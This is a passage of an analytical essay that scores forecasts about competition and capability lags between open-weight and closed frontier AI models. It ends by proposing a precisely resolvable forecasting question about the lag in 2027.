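Vipra and Korinek thought these barriers were much lower behind the frontier, where developers can use older chips, smaller models and engineers with less unpublished know-how. They therefore expected the market for the most advanced models to remain concentrated, with a few firms setting prices, and the market for less advanced models to be more competitive.

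Vipra and Korinek's forecast distinguishes the frontier from a fixed level of capability and does not treat the leader as permanent. They thought that early entrants would keep their advantage only by spending heavily on products, marketing and distribution. But they gave no date or number of firms, and the word "tendency" could fit almost any outcome. Only their statement that concentration was likely to continue at the frontier can be scored.

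The forecast has held for sales. *Kimi*, an essay from the venture capital firm Wing, gives figures for a Vercel service through which developers use many companies' models. Anthropic received 61% of the spending on it for 32% of the tokens. Its share alone contributes 3,721 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for spending and 1,024 to the index for tokens. Open-weight models carried 29% of the tokens but received under 4% of the spending, so closed models' tokens cost on average about ten times as much. These figures cover only one service's customers, but they match Vipra and Korinek's prediction that the leaders would charge high prices while many suppliers competed for the rest of the market.

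Closed models, as well as open-weight ones, compete behind the frontier. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) tracks the strongest model available at each price, for budgets from 1% of GPT-5's cost per task to three times that cost. An open-weight model was the best choice at 41% of those budgets in June 2026, but at only 3% by the end of October.

That steep fall overstates the change. Open-weight models still made up five of the 21 best buys in October, compared with eight of 19 in June, and all five were in the cheaper half of the range. The measure also doesn't count models that come a close second. Village, which sells data tools to businesses, published its figures days before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Still, the fall does show that closed developers compete hard on price as well as quality, which the contrast between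 open and closed models can obscure.

So far, Vipra and Korinek's forecast has held for sales and for competition behind the frontier. It has held in part for frontier training, where three developers lead instead of one. The forecast deserves limited credit, because the market already looked like this in 2023. The stronger idea of a natural monopoly has little support yet, since OpenAI lost its lead in sales and several firms still pay to train similar models.

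### Leaders too far ahead to catch

In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on an Anthropic presentation to investors. Anthropic planned to spend about $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best models at the time. It wrote that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles.

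The reasoning resembles Hoagy's. A lab whose models do a large share of the economy's work would have far more income than its rivals and could use those models to speed up its own research. The k in the formula for the lag would keep growing. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the claim, which gave investors a reason to put in money quickly.

Unlike most of the seven cases, this forecast has a date, but it concerns what happens after 2026, so nobody can score it conclusively yet. It also doesn't specify how many companies count as leaders or what "too far ahead" means. A reasonable test is whether a company outside the leading group of 2025 and 2026 matches the best public model in 2027 or 2028.

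The early evidence is mostly against the claim that the leaders of 2025 were pulling away from other developers. Moonshot ranked third in July 2026 with "far, far fewer resources", according to Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects. Thinking Machines Lab, one of the newest American labs, released its first model that summer, though Lambert did not put it in the same class as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

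Free models may make it harder for the leading companies to pull ahead. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". Lambert agrees with the economic part of that argument. Strong free models reduce the leaders' profits, which leaves them less to reinvest. They also lower investors' expectations of the leaders' future earnings, which makes it harder to raise money. He does not think these effects will stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

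The best argument for Anthropic's claim is that outsiders cannot see the labs' strongest models. Wing points out that labs may have unreleased models well ahead of anything public and may be using them to build the next ones, which could make a lead of a few months permanent. OpenAI and Anthropic held the top two places in Lambert's July ranking, and their advantage in computing power would matter more than it has so far if AI research becomes largely automatic. The public evidence goes against the claim, but the mechanism behind it has not been fully tested.

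### Doubleword's date for the end of the gap

In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, made the most precise of the four forecasts in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026). He measured the lag using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and fitted a straight line to it. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December.

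The forecast failed on 3 December. A comparison Raschka published that day puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind. Raschka used the Progress Index instead of the index Dborin used, but a 31-point gap between the leaders is too large to come from the choice of index.

Dborin had already shown why the line was unreliable. He repeated the calculation for each of the 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis publishes, and the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Much of the improvement came from coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. The lag had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks. He concluded that the same data could support a forecast of either no gap by Christmas or a steady five-month gap.

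A straight line also depends heavily on where it starts and ends. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives lags on the same index of 9.8 months in December 2024, 2.2 months in April 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Pro came out, and 3.4 months in June with GLM-5.2.

| Line drawn from December 2024 to | Fall in the lag per month | Date the lag reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 (2.2 months) | 0.48 months | September 2026 |
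| June 2026 (3.4 months) | 0.36 months | Around the end of March 2027 |

Adding two months of data changes the answer by half a year. The starting point also matters, because the lag was widest in December 2024 and a trend measured from a peak almost always slopes down.

A deeper problem with extending the line is that L in the lag formula reaches zero only when d is as large as k. At that point, copying saves a follower as much as the leader's extra computing power is worth. Copying cannot save much on a model that nobody has released yet, so each step towards the frontier should be harder than the last. An open-weight developer could still take the lead by inventing something, as DeepSeek nearly did with R1, but a trend in catching up is poor evidence that one will do so.

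The headline date was wrong, but Dborin's own caveat of a steady lag of a little under five months was close to Epoch AI's average of four months for early 2026.

### Lambert's bets, mid-2026

Nathan Lambert published a list of bets on open models in his newsletter, Interconnects, shortly before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Most of the bets follow from his argument that the future of the gap depends more on money than ability. He argues that open-weight labs have enough skilled people and computing power to keep up on established benchmarks, but need revenue to attract the investment required to keep doing so.

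Lambert was surprised that the closed labs had not already pulled away, given how much more computing power they had, but expected the American ones to "clearly draw ahead". His reasons included money and feedback from users. Customers bring difficult, realistic tasks to Claude Code and Codex every day, and the labs that run those tools can train on what works. A developer whose customers run its weights elsewhere gets much less of this feedback. He also thought closed models were more generally useful than open ones with similar scores, so benchmarks would understate their lead.

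By December the results were mixed.

| Bet | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| American closed labs clearly draw ahead | Not on popular tests, where the best open-weight model was about three months behind |
| Chinese open-weight labs have trouble raising money, perhaps by the end of 2026 | No clear sign by October, when Moonshot's valuation reportedly reached $50 billion |
| Open models gain share in repetitive, automated work | Probably right, though the evidence is indirect |
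| New ways to fund open models emerge | Started |
| Calls to ban open models recur without producing an effective ban | Right so far in the United States |
| American open models regain ground in use from early 2027 | Too early, but the supply has improved |

Kimi K3 soon provided evidence against the first bet. Lambert wrote that it had narrowed a gap that people had estimated at six to nine months to perhaps three to five, and that it had changed his view of the most likely outcomes. He deserves credit for revising that view publicly. But open models trail by more on the private tests, which supports his point that similar scores can hide a real difference.

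The evidence on automated work is indirect. Wing reports that open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's service nearly tripled in two months. This figure does not show what type of work the tokens were used for, but companies that automate a repetitive task have the strongest reason to look for cheap tokens.

The new funding comes partly through licences. Lambert's October lecture lists several open-weight models whose licences require larger businesses to make a separate agreement with the developer. For Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open, the threshold for companies that sell access to the model is $20 million in revenue. The developer can then earn something when other firms make money from its weights. This raises C in the inequality C > S and could keep developers publishing after they catch up. In December, Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, called it crucial to find out whether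 such licences bring in money, because that would show whether the recent releases are the start of a lasting trend.

Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. China's political support became more explicit in July, when President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that the country was committed to open-source AI. However, the export controls his government proposed in October could still slow a release.

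American releases have also picked up. Amazon published Ergo about four months after closing its advanced AI laboratory, and Thinking Machines Lab and Nvidia released new open models in the autumn. Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, so by Raschka's measure the best American open-weight model was still about three months behind the best Chinese one. Lambert's bet, though, was about how many people use American models, and strong releases do not guarantee more users.

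Several of these bets are worded so vaguely that they would be hard to lose. "Clearly draw ahead" doesn't specify by how much, and "funding difficulties" could mean anything from a delayed share sale to a bankruptcy. Lambert gave dates for some of the bets, which is an improvement on most of the earlier forecasts, but two people could still read the same news in 2027 and disagree about whether he was right.

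### One bet rewritten as a question

His main bet, on the gap, can be turned into a question with a definite answer:

**Will the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by an average of six months or more during 2027?**

- **Measure:** the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index, averaged over every day from 1 January to 31 December 2027. An open-weight model counts as a match under the rule that Epoch AI used in 2026, which accepts a model that beats the closed one in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scoring.
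- **Threshold:** 6.0 months or more resolves as yes, and anything less as no.
- **Date:** 31 January 2028, using the scores published by then, so that Epoch AI has a month to test models released in December.
- **Resolution source:** Epoch AI's published average for the year. If there is none, the resolver calculates it from Epoch AI's table of models, which gives release dates, availability and scores.
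- **Which models count:** open-weight models count from the day anyone can download them, whatever the licence, and closed models from the day the public can use them. Unreleased models do not count.
- **If the index ends:** the question is void.

A stricter matching rule would have raised Epoch AI's average for early 2026 from four months to six. The choice of index also matters, since Barry's estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity would already be enough for a yes.

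Epoch AI's published averages have included three, 3.5 and four months, so ordinary noise is unlikely to push the present figure to six. A forecaster who expects no change should therefore lean strongly towards no.

The formula L + R/2, where L is the lag at release and R is the wait for the next open leader, gives an idea of what a yes would require. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released 100 days after Kimi K3's. At that pace R/2 is about 1.6 months, so the lag at release would have to average at least 4.4 months. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3 was 3.1 months behind at release and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 2.1 months behind.

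The funding shortage Lambert described could make the lag that long. In the earlier example, doubling the leaders' advantage in computing power added 4.6 months to the lag. But he expected the effect on capabilities to appear three to nine months after the money ran short, so a shortage that began at the end of 2026 would not affect capabilities until sometime between spring and autumn of 2027. If the lag were four months through June and 8.6 months from July, it would average 6.3 months for 2027, barely a yes. If the increase came in October instead, the average would be about 5.2 months and the answer would be no, even if his reasoning were right.

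Asking the same question about 2028 would deal with the delay. Asking it at three, six and nine months would also show how large a change a forecaster expects, because someone who gives 30% to six months and 25% to nine expects a different future from someone who gives 30% and 2%. A yes would still not prove Lambert's explanation, since closed labs could pull ahead through a new invention while Chinese labs had plenty of money. Testing the funding part would need a separate question, such as whether Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax sells new shares at a lower valuation than in its previous round.
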